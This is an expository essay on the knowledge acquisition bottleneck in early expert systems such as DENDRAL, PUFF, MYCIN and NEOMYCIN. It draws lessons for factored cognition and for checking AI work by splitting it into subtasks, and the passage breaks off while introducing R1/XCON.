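# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck in expert systems and what it predicts for decomposing expert judgment

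## Expert systems, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck and factored cognition

An expert system is a computer program that does a specialist's task, such as diagnosing an infection or working out the structure of a molecule, by applying knowledge obtained largely from human specialists. Researchers at Stanford University started one of the earliest, the chemistry program DENDRAL, in 1965, and many others followed over the next two decades. Most of these programs held their knowledge as if-then rules that link conditions in a case to a conclusion or an action. Their builders found that getting knowledge out of experts and into rules limited what the programs could do, and they called this limit the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

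The finding matters again for supervising AI. AI systems now produce work that people struggle to judge as a whole, so some researchers propose splitting it into small pieces that people can check one at a time. Somebody then has to say what parts a good judgment consists of, which is close to what the builders of expert systems asked of doctors and chemists.

### How an expert system works

The rule base is the full set of rules, and the inference engine is a general program that decides which rules apply to a case and combines their results. The knowledge engineer questions the expert and writes down the rules. Builders keep the rule base separate from the engine so that people can change the rules without touching the rest of the program. Bruce Buchanan (1981) explains in *Research on Expert Systems* that this matters because a rule base grows more by repeated correction than by one bulk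 transfer of facts. The separation also lets a team replace one rule base with another, as the Stanford group did when it built PUFF, a program for lung-function tests, on the engine of MYCIN, a program for infections.

Suppose a knowledge engineer has interviewed a building surveyor about damp walls and come away with three rules. (A damp-proof course is a waterproof layer that builders lay near the foot of a wall.)

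1. If the damp patch is on the lowest floor and stops within a metre of the floor, then the water is rising from the ground.
2. If the water is rising from the ground and the wall has a damp-proof course, then something is carrying water past the course.
3. If something is carrying water past the course and the soil outside lies higher than the course, then dig the soil away.

A householder wants to know what to do about her wall. The engine starts with rule 3, the only rule that ends in advice, and tries to establish its conditions. One condition is that something is carrying water past the damp-proof course. Nobody has entered this fact, but rule 2 concludes it, so the engine tries rule 2 next. Rule 2 requires the water to be rising from the ground, which rule 1 concludes. Rule 1 depends on where the patch is and how high it reaches. No rule concludes either, so the program asks the householder,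 who types "lowest floor" and "80 centimetres". These answers satisfy rule 1, and the engine records that the water is rising. It returns to rule 2, asks whether the wall has a damp-proof course, gets a yes, and records that something is carrying water past it. It then returns to rule 3, asks about the soil outside, gets another yes, and prints the advice to dig.

This procedure is called backward chaining because the engine works back from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. MYCIN's engine used backward chaining, while DENDRAL's worked forward from the data. Buchanan preferred working forward in one respect, because an expert could more easily predict what a new rule would do.

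Experts are seldom certain, so builders often attached a confidence value to each rule. If the surveyor gives rules 1, 2 and 3 confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, a simple engine multiplies them along the chain and gives the advice a confidence of 0.72. Edward Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, cared less about the rigour of such schemes than about whether experts and users found them natural. He wanted the whole line of reasoning open to inspection, so that a user could ask why the program needed a fact and see the rule that required it.

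### Feigenbaum's two claims

Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford group, drew two lessons from its first decade. First, he held that a program's ability comes primarily from the specialist's knowledge it contains, and only very secondarily from the generality and power of its inference method. His group had argued this in 1971 by comparison with human experts, who are strong problem solvers in their own field but weak ones elsewhere, so that a chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

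The evidence came from DENDRAL, a program that generated candidate structures for a molecule and tested them against data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and records the fragments. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum describes the experiments of 1966 to 1968 as "titrating in" more and more chemical knowledge while the search method stayed ordinary. The answers improved with each addition, and he summarized the result in a 1968 paper as "in the knowledge lies the power". By comparison, the table of domain facts in the General Problem Solver, a leading AI project of the early 1960s, had perhaps two dozen entries by his recollection. The largest single improvement he reports came in a difficult analysis where knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million plausible structures. After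 the team added a simple theory for interpreting data from a second instrument, only the correct structure remained.

These results are better evidence that knowledge matters than that method doesn't, because the group added knowledge while keeping the method roughly constant and never tried stronger methods with the same knowledge. Still, when DENDRAL worked from instrument data, it matched human experts only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had supplied specialist knowledge. That pattern is hard to explain if its performance depended mainly on the method. A decade later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum named the idea the Knowledge Principle: to perform a complex task well, a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates.

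Feigenbaum also wrote that most of what a specialist brings to a task consists of good guesses and good practice, and that much of it is private. The expert is willing to share it but unable to, because he "knows more than he is aware of knowing". As evidence, Feigenbaum pointed to doctoral training and medical internships, long apprenticeships that nobody would need if the textbooks contained what the masters know.

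Such knowledge is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person uses in acting or judging but cannot fully put into words. Feigenbaum, however, wrote in 1977 that a second party could uncover an expert's private knowledge by careful, painstaking analysis, as long as the expert was working on a large number of highly specific problems. He added that experts could sometimes do this themselves. To draw out what the chemist Carl Djerassi knew, Feigenbaum's team showed him deliberately poor output from DENDRAL, waited for him to call it stupid, and then asked what he knew about mass spectrometry that they did not. Thirty years later, Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that he did not believe in tacit knowledge at all, because an interviewer who asks about specific situations can "dig it out".

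The Djerassi story is good evidence that experts can say more when they are shown a concrete mistake, but it doesn't show how much they still leave unsaid. An interviewer who works from cases hears only about the knowledge those cases call for. When the expert stops adding anything new, the interviewer will find it difficult to tell whether the expert has nothing left to add or the cases have stopped being informative.

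Feigenbaum acknowledged that extracting knowledge from experts took time. His 1977 paper describes Meta-DENDRAL, a program that inferred rules of mass spectrometry from recorded spectra instead of from interviews. He explained that his group built it partly because they recognized that acquiring domain knowledge was "the bottleneck problem" in building applied systems. The diagnosis therefore dates from August 1977 at the latest, and by then his group was trying to remedy the problem by getting some of the rules from data. By the mid-1980s the phrase was in common use. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) used it in the subtitle of *CYC*, their plan for a very large store of common-sense knowledge.

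### Three separate difficulties

That subtitle pairs the knowledge acquisition bottleneck with brittleness, meaning abrupt failure, often without warning, on cases outside those a system was built for. Naming both is useful because "bottleneck" easily becomes a label for everything that went wrong with expert systems. There were at least three difficulties, and a project can have any one of them without the others.

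**Experts cannot state much of their reasoning.** The surveyor may glance at a wall and say "rising damp" before she has measured anything. If the knowledge engineer asks how she knew, she offers the one-metre rule, which is true but may have played little part in her judgment. Textbooks are not much help because, as Buchanan observed, high performance depends on the specialised knowledge that separates experts from novices, and that knowledge is, almost by definition, not codified in print. This difficulty arises early in a project, while the engineer is still filling the rule base.

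**Rules fail outside their range.** Suppose a householder has a damp patch on her basement wall. The patch is on the lowest floor and stops at 80 centimetres, the wall has a damp-proof course, and the soil outside certainly lies higher than the course. All three rules apply, so the program recommends digging away the ground her basement is built in. The rule base doesn't mark basements as a different kind of case. Buchanan listed this among the limits of the expert systems of his day, which contained little information about their own assumptions and gave users little guidance on whether a new problem was suitable.

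**Rules take effort to keep correct.** A leaking pipe under the floor can leave the same mark on a wall as rising damp. A house with such a pipe is an exception, a case in which a generally correct rule gives the wrong result. The knowledge engineer might repair rule 1 by adding the condition "and no water pipe runs under the floor". But then the rule no longer applies to houses that have a sound pipe and real rising damp, and because rules 2 and 3 depend on rule 1, those households get no advice. The engineer therefore has to rerun the old cases after each change, and the more rules there are, the more of them a change can affect.

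Buchanan reports an estimate by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, that the rule base of Michie's own system grew by about two rules a week, or roughly a hundred a year, counting the time spent finding and correcting errors. This is one builder's estimate from a private communication, so it is reliable to an order of magnitude at best. Buchanan thought the pace of MYCIN was comparable and concluded that an expert system could cover only a narrow slice of a field. Adding experts did not obviously help, because their contributions could conflict in ways too subtle for a program or a knowledge engineer to catch. A single expert therefore usually had to oversee the whole rule base.

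If the surveyor stated every rule she uses for ordinary houses, she would fully solve the first of these problems, but the program would still fail on basements. Using the program only on ordinary houses would avoid that failure, but it would still need constant repair as building methods change.

### What factored cognition is for

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small, mostly independent subtasks and combining the answers. Developers commonly train AI systems by rewarding good results, without supervising the reasoning behind them. In a talk on factored cognition, the non-profit research organisation Ought (2018) argued that this makes it hard to become confident that a system is aligned, meaning that all its work is directed at the task people intended. Alignment is a property of how the system reaches its decisions, which people don't observe when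 they supervise only its results.

Ought's alternative was to supervise the steps of reasoning as well. A bad outcome could then arise only through a sequence of steps that people had endorsed, which Ought called far from a guarantee but a much better starting point. Ought's later primer, *Factored Cognition*, applies the idea to large language models. It contrasts process-based systems, where people supervise the steps of a task breakdown they can understand, with outcome-based systems, where they supervise only the final result.

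Decomposition is most clearly appealing when nobody can judge the whole. An AI system might give an insurer a 300-page report on why a block of flats is damp and recommend repairs costing millions. The insurer has no quick way to tell whether the report is right. But a clerk can check that a moisture reading on page 40 matches the instrument's log, and an engineer can check that one conclusion follows from two readings. Each of these is a checkable subtask, a part of a larger judgment that someone can verify without redoing the whole. If enough of the report can be split into such subtasks, people can together supervise work that none of them could judge alone.

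In Ought's 2018 design, a person receives a question in a "workspace" and may answer it, make notes, or ask sub-questions. Every sub-question goes to a different person, who sees only what the question includes, works for perhaps 15 minutes, and can ask further sub-questions within a budget. Answers go back to whoever asked. The time limit and isolation are meant to keep anyone from building up a private understanding of the problem that others could not inspect. A question can include a pointer to a large object, such as a book, so a worker can open the relevant part without reading the rest.

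Such a tree of questions roughly doubles in size with every level, so people could not staff it for long. Ought planned to record what people did in small trees, train a model to imitate their answers, and then use copies of that model as the workers in the next tree. Ought said it was "trying to succeed where GOFAI failed", GOFAI being "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules. It claimed that its main advantage was being able to design computations that would take an extremely large amount of work, since it never meant to carry them out in full. It also named tasks that might be hard to split, such as checking a politician's claim, where people seem to rely partly on heuristics that they find difficult to put into words.

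A rubric splits the assessment of an answer in the same way. Experts write a list of criteria, and the grader scores the answer on them one by one.

### The comparison, piece by piece

| In an expert system | In factored cognition | The damp wall, split into subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Subtask | "Here is a photograph of the patch. Is the water rising from the ground?" |
| Knowledge engineer | Designer of the decomposition | Whoever decided to ask about the water, the damp-proof course and the soil |
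| Inference engine | Recombination of the answers | Someone reads the three answers and writes the advice |

Rules in expert systems and subtasks in factored cognition have to meet nearly the same requirements. Feigenbaum wanted each rule to hold a "chunk" of knowledge that means something to the specialist by itself, small enough to understand and large enough to matter. Ought similarly wants to break thinking into relatively small, semantically meaningful pieces. Both approaches also need the pieces to be largely independent. Feigenbaum warned that rules cannot represent modularity that a field does not have, though he thought that trying to write them was a good way to discover how much it has. Ought also treats it as an open research question whether complex thinking can be broken into such pieces.

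In factored cognition, whoever designs the decomposition plays the role of the knowledge engineer. Ought calls a program that describes how to break down a task a "recipe", and someone has to write it, just as someone has to write an expert system's rules. In the 2018 design, everyone in the tree who asks a sub-question does a little of this work, and a worker can delegate it by asking what approach to take. The designer also has more freedom than a knowledge engineer, who tries to record what the expert actually knows. Ought aimed for reasoning that people would endorse on reflection, and expected that making thought explicit would change it.

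The inference engine corresponds to the step that combines the answers. The engine follows a fixed procedure to pass the conclusion of rule 1 to rule 2 and on to rule 3. In the tree, each answer goes back to the worker who asked for it, who uses it to reply to the level above.

An expert system's engine matches rules mechanically, whereas in factored cognition a person or a model does each subtask. For rule 1, the engine compares 80 centimetres with a metre, and no other fact about the wall can affect the result. A person who gets the photograph can notice the washing machine against the damp patch, even though the question's designers hadn't thought of washing machines.

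## What the medical rules of PUFF and MYCIN captured and left out

An engine that only compares entries with thresholds works best when the case already consists of measurements. PUFF, the lung-function program that the Stanford group built with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, worked mostly from measurements. A patient breathes in and out through a tube while an instrument records air volumes and flow rates. PUFF combines these figures with a few items from the patient's record, such as age and smoking history, and prints a report for the referring physician on whether the lungs are diseased, in what way and how badly.

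### PUFF: 55 rules in under 50 hours

All of PUFF's knowledge of lung diagnosis was in 55 rules. Knowledge engineers got them from a lung physiologist using 100 cases chosen to span the range of diseases. Feigenbaum wrote that no medical textbook of the time recorded these rules. The engineers entered each rule as it emerged and then ran more cases. The results sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the expert, because the rules entered so far led logically to gaps, inconsistencies and wrong diagnoses.

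Rule 31 has four conditions:

1. The patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways.
2. The patient has at least a mild diffusion defect, meaning that gas passes poorly from the lungs into the blood.
3. Total lung capacity is at least 110% of the value predicted for the patient.
4. The share of that capacity still in the lungs after a full breath out is at least 10 percentage points above the prediction.

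If all four hold, PUFF concludes with a confidence of 0.9 that the obstructive disease is emphysema and adds a sentence to the report listing the supporting findings. Feigenbaum printed the results for one patient who had been referred with a diagnosis of bronchitis. This patient had moderately severe obstruction, a diffusing capacity at 48% of the predicted value, a lung capacity at 127%, and a share of trapped air 21 points too high, so Rule 31 applied. PUFF also counted the patient's productive cough as a sign of bronchitis, and its report diagnosed a mixture of the two diseases.

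The team then ran PUFF on 150 cases that it had not used in writing the rules and compared the program's diagnoses with an expert's. Agreement ranged from about 90% to 100%, depending on the disease and on whether a match required the same severity or allowed a difference of one degree. The team had spent less than 50 hours with the expert to get that far. That figure excludes the years of work on MYCIN's engine, which PUFF borrowed. Comparing the program with a specialist also can't reveal mistakes that both make. But agreement with a specialist is the right measure of how well the team extracted the expert's knowledge, and by that measure 55 rules captured most of what this task needed.

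PUFF's task made the program much easier to build. The instrument supplied the measurements, so nobody had to put into words how a sick patient looks or sounds. PUFF read one set of results, taken at one time, and chose from a short list of diseases and severities. Its report also had a settled form, so the engineers could compare it with the expert's and see exactly where the two differed. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the Stanford group's experiments with MYCIN and its relatives. Its closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, lists similar conditions under which a program of this kind suits a problem: a fixed list of possible conclusions, a single snapshot of data, a narrow scope and a bounded vocabulary.

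### MYCIN and its certainty factors

MYCIN's inputs were less helpful than PUFF's. It advised physicians on antibiotics for patients with bacteria in the blood or with meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It could choose from 120 organisms, though rules tied only 25 of them directly to evidence. Some questions asked for plain facts, such as whether the patient had burns, but others asked whether the patient's history was consistent with epiglottitis, a throat infection, or whether the physician suspected recent alcoholism. Answering the latter required a small diagnostic judgment, so MYCIN still depended partly on the physician's expertise.

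This is MYCIN's Rule 543 in slightly plainer words. If a patient has meningitis, the meningitis is bacterial, the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids (drugs that dampen the immune response), then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The numbers are certainty factors, on a scale that runs from −1 for definitely false to 1 for definitely true. When the conditions of a rule are themselves uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's number by the certainty of the weakest condition. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, it combines them like this:

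combined certainty = *a* + *b* × (1 − *a*)

If the patient on steroids is also an alcoholic, rule 535, which covers adult alcoholics with bacterial meningitis, gives *E. coli* a certainty of 0.2. Together the two rules give 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. If the patient's white blood cell count is also very low, another rule supports *E. coli* at 0.75, and the total rises to 0.52 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.88. Each rule's certainty is multiplied by the gap between the current total and 1 before it is added, so the total never passes 1 and the order of the rules doesn't matter. MYCIN combined the evidence against a conclusion in the same way and subtracted the result.

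It is hard to say what a certainty factor of 0.4 means, because the number in a causal rule usually mixes how likely a cause is with how important it is to consider that cause when choosing drugs. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team who later studied its rules at length, explained this in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983). MYCIN's advice hardly depended on the exact values, so this ambiguity was not a serious weakness. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, reports that Clancey and a colleague varied the certainty factors over a wide range and that the program's decisions changed very little. The team concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the numbers on them.

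### Tracing a wrong answer with TEIRESIAS

If the content of the rules matters most, the expert needs a way to find the rule behind a bad answer. Randall Davis wrote a program called TEIRESIAS so that a physician could do this without knowing how to program. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints one repair from start to finish. MYCIN has attributed a blood infection to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*, and the expert begins the repair by replying that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus* are missing.

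1. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which produced *Pseudomonas*. One of its conditions is that the broader category of the organism is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but objects that MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
2. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that might have concluded this and marks the condition that failed in each. One of them, for example, covers only infections that patients catch in hospital. The expert accepts both rules and answers that a rule is missing.
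3. The expert types a new rule in English. If the patient has a primary infection of the blood and the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, then the category is Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8. TEIRESIAS misreads this at first, and the expert corrects it with a few commands.
4. TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with older ones on the same topic and points out that most of them also mention where the organism entered the body. The expert agrees to add this, and TEIRESIAS fills in the digestive tract, which is the entry for this patient.
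5. TEIRESIAS runs the case again. MYCIN now has a category for the organism, so Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule that needed the category produces *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. One new rule has removed all three errors.

Davis worked from specific mistakes, as Feigenbaum's team had with Djerassi, because an expert would struggle to answer a question as broad as "What should I know about the patient?" TEIRESIAS added a way to lead the expert to the exact place where the reasoning went wrong.

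The demonstration was staged, however. Davis created the error by deleting an existing rule, and the expert in the exchange is Davis himself. He granted that adding one rule at a time suits a rule base that is nearly complete, and that he had only briefly considered how to work out a new rule's effect on all the others. Running the case again shows that this patient now comes out right, which is weak evidence about the next one. Step 4 deserves some suspicion too, because TEIRESIAS suggested the extra condition on the grounds that similar rules had one and this patient satisfied it, and neither of those is a medical reason. (Ripple-down rules, a later method, builds an entire rule base out of such case-by-case corrections.)

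### The blinded trial

The MYCIN team had twice asked specialists to judge the program's advice on blood infections, and both times the specialists approved of about 75% of it. The team found this disappointing, but nobody knew how a human consultant would have scored. The specialists also knew they were assessing a computer, and one objected that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

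*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs from the same written summaries. The treatment the hospital had actually given served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

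Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that a program had written any of them. Each rater first wrote their own recommendation, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most raters accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
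|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
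| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty specialist. The ten prescribers were not all equally good (p < 0.01), as expected with a student among them, but ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN above the top specialists. The raters also disagreed a lot. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, four raters had prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four wanted a second drug with it.

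*The Problem of Evaluation* reports that Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the data and found that two randomly chosen raters agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. When he scored the raters' own recommendations against one another, they averaged about 70%, and half of the raters did better than any of the ten prescribers. It is fair to conclude that MYCIN's advice was about as good as that of Stanford's specialists, in a field where specialists often differ.

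That is still a strong result for a few hundred if-then rules. But it covers only part of what a consultant does, because someone had already examined each patient and decided what to include in the summary. The team also meant to try MYCIN on the hospital wards but never did, and stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978.

### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN performed as well as specialists, so its rules looked like good teaching material. Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used them to take medical students through cases. He first thought of this as applied engineering, but soon found that the rules left out much of what a teacher has to explain. His main example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

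Clancey had puzzled over MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children soon after joining the project in 1975. He understood every word of it but could not see why it was correct. The full argument is that tetracycline, an antibiotic, binds in a young child's developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which is undesirable, so the physician should not give the drug. MYCIN's rule contains only the child's age and the prohibition.

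For most children the missing steps make no difference, because they are the same every time. They matter when a child has an infection that may be fatal and tetracycline is the drug that would treat it. Clancey pointed out that a physician who understands the rule can break it deliberately, since stained teeth are better than death. MYCIN could not do this. A knowledge engineer could add an exception for dangerous infections, but someone has to know the reason for the rule to think of the exception.

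The tetracycline rule has a different gap from the surveyor's glance at a damp wall, because the physicians could state the rule but left out the reason for it. Asking for the reason would not always have helped. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously went through. Some had perhaps never learned the full causal explanation. A knowledge engineer who insisted on a reason for every rule would have collected many guesses.

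### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, which he called structure, strategy and support. Rule 543, the one about steroids, lacks all three.

**Support** is the knowledge that justifies a rule. For example, steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Clancey looked at several other expert systems of the period, and none of them reasoned with such knowledge either.

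**Structure** is the set of categories that relate one rule to another. Steroid treatment is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, making the patient a "compromised host". The three organisms in the rule are all gram-negative rods, a group of bacteria that physicians count among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN recorded none of this, and its rule base didn't even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

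**Strategy** is the plan that determines when to consider a rule. A physician faced with bacterial meningitis might consider the common causes first, then ask whether the patient has weakened defences against infection to decide whether to consider more causes.

The missing structure could affect MYCIN's arithmetic. In the worked example above, *E. coli* reached 0.88 partly because the patient was taking steroids and had a low white cell count. Both facts count as evidence because they indicate a weak immune system. The formula combines them as if they were independent, which arguably counts the same weakness twice. Nobody could have noticed this from either rule alone, because neither mentions the immune system.

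MYCIN's rules also used the same if-then form for very different kinds of statement. Some identify an organism by its properties, while others state causes, definitions, or everyday facts, such as that male patients are not pregnant. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds chance associations to the list. If left-handed people happened to have more *E. coli* infections at one hospital, the rule for that would look just like the rule that all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods, even though the gram-negative rule holds everywhere and the left-handedness rule would probably fail at the next hospital.

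### How the order of clauses hid a plan

The strategy was not entirely absent from MYCIN. Its authors had built some of it into the order in which they wrote the conditions of a rule. Rule 535, the one about alcoholics, has five:

1. The patient's infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

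The order of the conditions doesn't change the rule's medical meaning, but MYCIN's engine tests them from first to last. To test a condition, it settles the wider question behind it. Condition 1 makes the engine determine which infection the patient has, and condition 3 makes it determine which type of meningitis. It considers the patient's drinking only after that. About 40 rules for the causes of bacterial meningitis begin with the same three conditions, which make MYCIN determine whether there is an infection, then whether it is meningitis, then whether it is bacterial, and finally which bacterium is responsible. This is a sensible plan that works from the general to the particular, but no rule states it. Clancey found it by diagramming how the rules called on one another.

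Condition 4, which checks the patient's age, comes before condition 5, which checks for alcoholism, for an unrelated reason. The order relies on the assumption that children are not alcoholics, so checking age first spares the user an unnecessary question. If someone swapped the two conditions, MYCIN would reach the same diagnosis but might ask whether a young child is an alcoholic. If someone moved condition 5 to the top, MYCIN might ask about alcohol before establishing that the patient had meningitis. A physician reviewing only the medical content would find nothing wrong with either version.

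The order of the rules, by contrast, meant nothing. MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Its questions in one consultation were about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection caught in hospital, throat infection, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns, in that order. A student would waste effort looking for logic in this sequence, but would miss the plan by ignoring the order of the conditions within a rule.

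### Why GUIDON failed and what NEOMYCIN changed

GUIDON depended on MYCIN's explanations, which consisted entirely of rules and goals. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether a patient is a compromised host, and the user types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings the reply that this bears on whether the patient has received steroids, and a third produces Rule 543. All three replies are accurate, but they don't explain why steroids make *E. coli* more likely or why the question comes up at this point in the consultation.

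A physician using MYCIN for advice could often fill in what the rules left out. A student needs the reason for a rule to remember it, and needs the plan to work through the next patient without the program. GUIDON could supply neither. It was also a poor basis for interpreting a student's actions, because physicians concentrate on a few promising hypotheses and choose questions to test them, while MYCIN worked through every applicable rule in numerical order.

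Davis had already tried to make some strategy explicit with meta-rules, which are rules about the order in which to use other rules. One of them, for pelvic abscesses, makes MYCIN try its rules about Enterobacteriaceae before its rules about another group of bacteria. Clancey objected that this meta-rule leaves out the principle behind it, which is that a physician should consider common causes first. Every other type of infection would need its own meta-rule, and those would leave out the principle too.

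Clancey and Letsinger therefore reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN, whose meta-rules contain no medical facts. One meta-rule, which comes after a rule about common causes, is to pursue any unusual causes of the current hypothesis. The medical facts are stored separately under labels such as "cause", "subtype" and "unusual causes". If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the meta-rule looks up "unusual causes" and finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*. NEOMYCIN adds these to its list and considers them in turn. A low white cell count is relevant to gram-negative rods, but NEOMYCIN first asks more broadly whether the patient is a compromised host, much as a physician would. A tutor can now teach the principle once and illustrate it with many diseases.

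The separation took many hours of work with the people who wrote the rules, because they had kept no record of what each condition was for. NEOMYCIN also left some strategy unwritten, such as why it considers alternatives at the same level of detail before going deeper. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, argued for the new design from its logic and reported no trial of whether students learned more from it. The same paper notes that PUFF's rules had hidden steps of this kind. Janice Aikins had rebuilt PUFF as CENTAUR, which listed the steps openly, such as determining the subtype after confirming obstructive disease, but still gave no reason for them. So even in PUFF, the easy case of extraction, the rules left part of the plan unwritten.

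MYCIN matched specialists without any of the missing knowledge. That is a fair objection to all of this, and Clancey accepted it. He thought the uniform rules may even have helped, because they let the team build and test the program quickly when people understood little about how experts reason. He also doubted that rewriting the rules around the causes of disease would have improved diagnosis, because physicians often can't observe how an organism entered the body and frequently infer it from the diagnosis.

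Leaving out the reasons behind rules makes an expert system more brittle, because those reasons matter when a case falls outside the rules. Several years before Clancey wrote, meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but freak winds had carried the organisms to these patients. A physician who knows how the infection spreads can make sense of such a case, but MYCIN's rules could not diagnose it.

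### Whether a written reason shows that a rule is correct

The obvious remedy is to have experts write down a reason for every rule, and the MYCIN team partly did this. Rule writers could attach a justification as text, but the program could not reason with it. TEIRESIAS also asked the expert to explain each change, because the project's physicians had occasionally been astonished by an old rule that made no sense to them. For the new rule in the repair described above, Davis wrote that the system had failed to realise it could conclude the category and that Rule 184 had therefore given the wrong identity. This explains why he added the rule but gives no medical grounds for believing it.

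Clancey originally thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. A decade after his article, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) called it a "design rationale", a record of what was wrong with the previous version, given how people were using it. He argued that people can produce any number of justifications for or against a rule as circumstances change, so having one on file doesn't establish that the rule is true.

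One of his earlier examples supports him. Medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but the sign is still useful. A reviewer who believed the explanation would have approved a sound rule for a false reason, and one who later learned it was false might have rejected the rule.

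Causal reasons are still necessary. Davis's note is a good design rationale by Clancey's later standard, and it would help the next engineer who wondered where the rule came from. But it would not help a physician decide when to ignore the rule. That requires a causal explanation like the one about tetracycline and teeth, even though the explanation may turn out to be incomplete or wrong.

Clancey also came to see a drawback to making everything explicit. NEOMYCIN had a general rule to ask broad questions before narrow ones. An engineer could replace it with the exact circumstances in which this is worthwhile, such as when the user is in a hurry and the narrow finding is rare. But then the program would need to be told whether the user was in a hurry, and it would stop asking broad questions in other situations where they might have helped.

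### Approving the rules one by one

During the repair with TEIRESIAS, the expert correctly approved the three existing rules he reviewed, but MYCIN's answer was still wrong because a rule was missing. A physician could miss the hidden plan in the same way, agreeing with each of the 40 meningitis rules without learning that their first three conditions controlled the course of the whole consultation.

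Meanings could drift in the same way. In MYCIN's rules, the term "significant" referred both to evidence of infection and to cultures free of contamination. Each rule that used the word gave acceptable results, so there was no pressure to separate the two meanings, but the rules became harder to understand and change. Clancey at first blamed this on poor design, but by 1993 he thought it happens whenever people extend a set of written concepts.

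Someone who checks a single subtask of a larger judgment is in much the same position as these physicians. The check can establish that the answer to the subtask is right, but not that the subtasks cover everything that matters. It also can't establish that the judgment was split up that way for good reasons, unless those reasons are written down too.

Testing the program on whole cases can catch some of what this misses, as the blinded trial did when it compared MYCIN's complete recommendations with those of physicians. Clancey described another way in 1993. If he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students before building any tutor and show them cases it handled well. He would then challenge them to find patients in the clinic whose cases it couldn't handle and to explain why it failed.

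## How R1/XCON split its task and why its rules kept changing

R1 was a program that worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version in 1979, and DEC, which called the program XCON, expanded it through the 1980s. From 1980, factory staff who used R1's plans reported the ones they thought were wrong. Clancey wanted students to treat MYCIN in much the same way. McDermott counted R1's rules by what they were for, so we can compare the knowledge used to split up the job with the knowledge used for the details.

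### Turning an order into a layout

DEC let its customers choose from a long list of options, and most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. An order for a VAX-11/780, the model R1 started with, typically included about 90 of the 420 components DEC supported. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, describes how employees called technical editors checked by hand that the parts made a working computer, added any that were missing, and drew diagrams showing the technicians where everything went. The work had become a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate it had failed.

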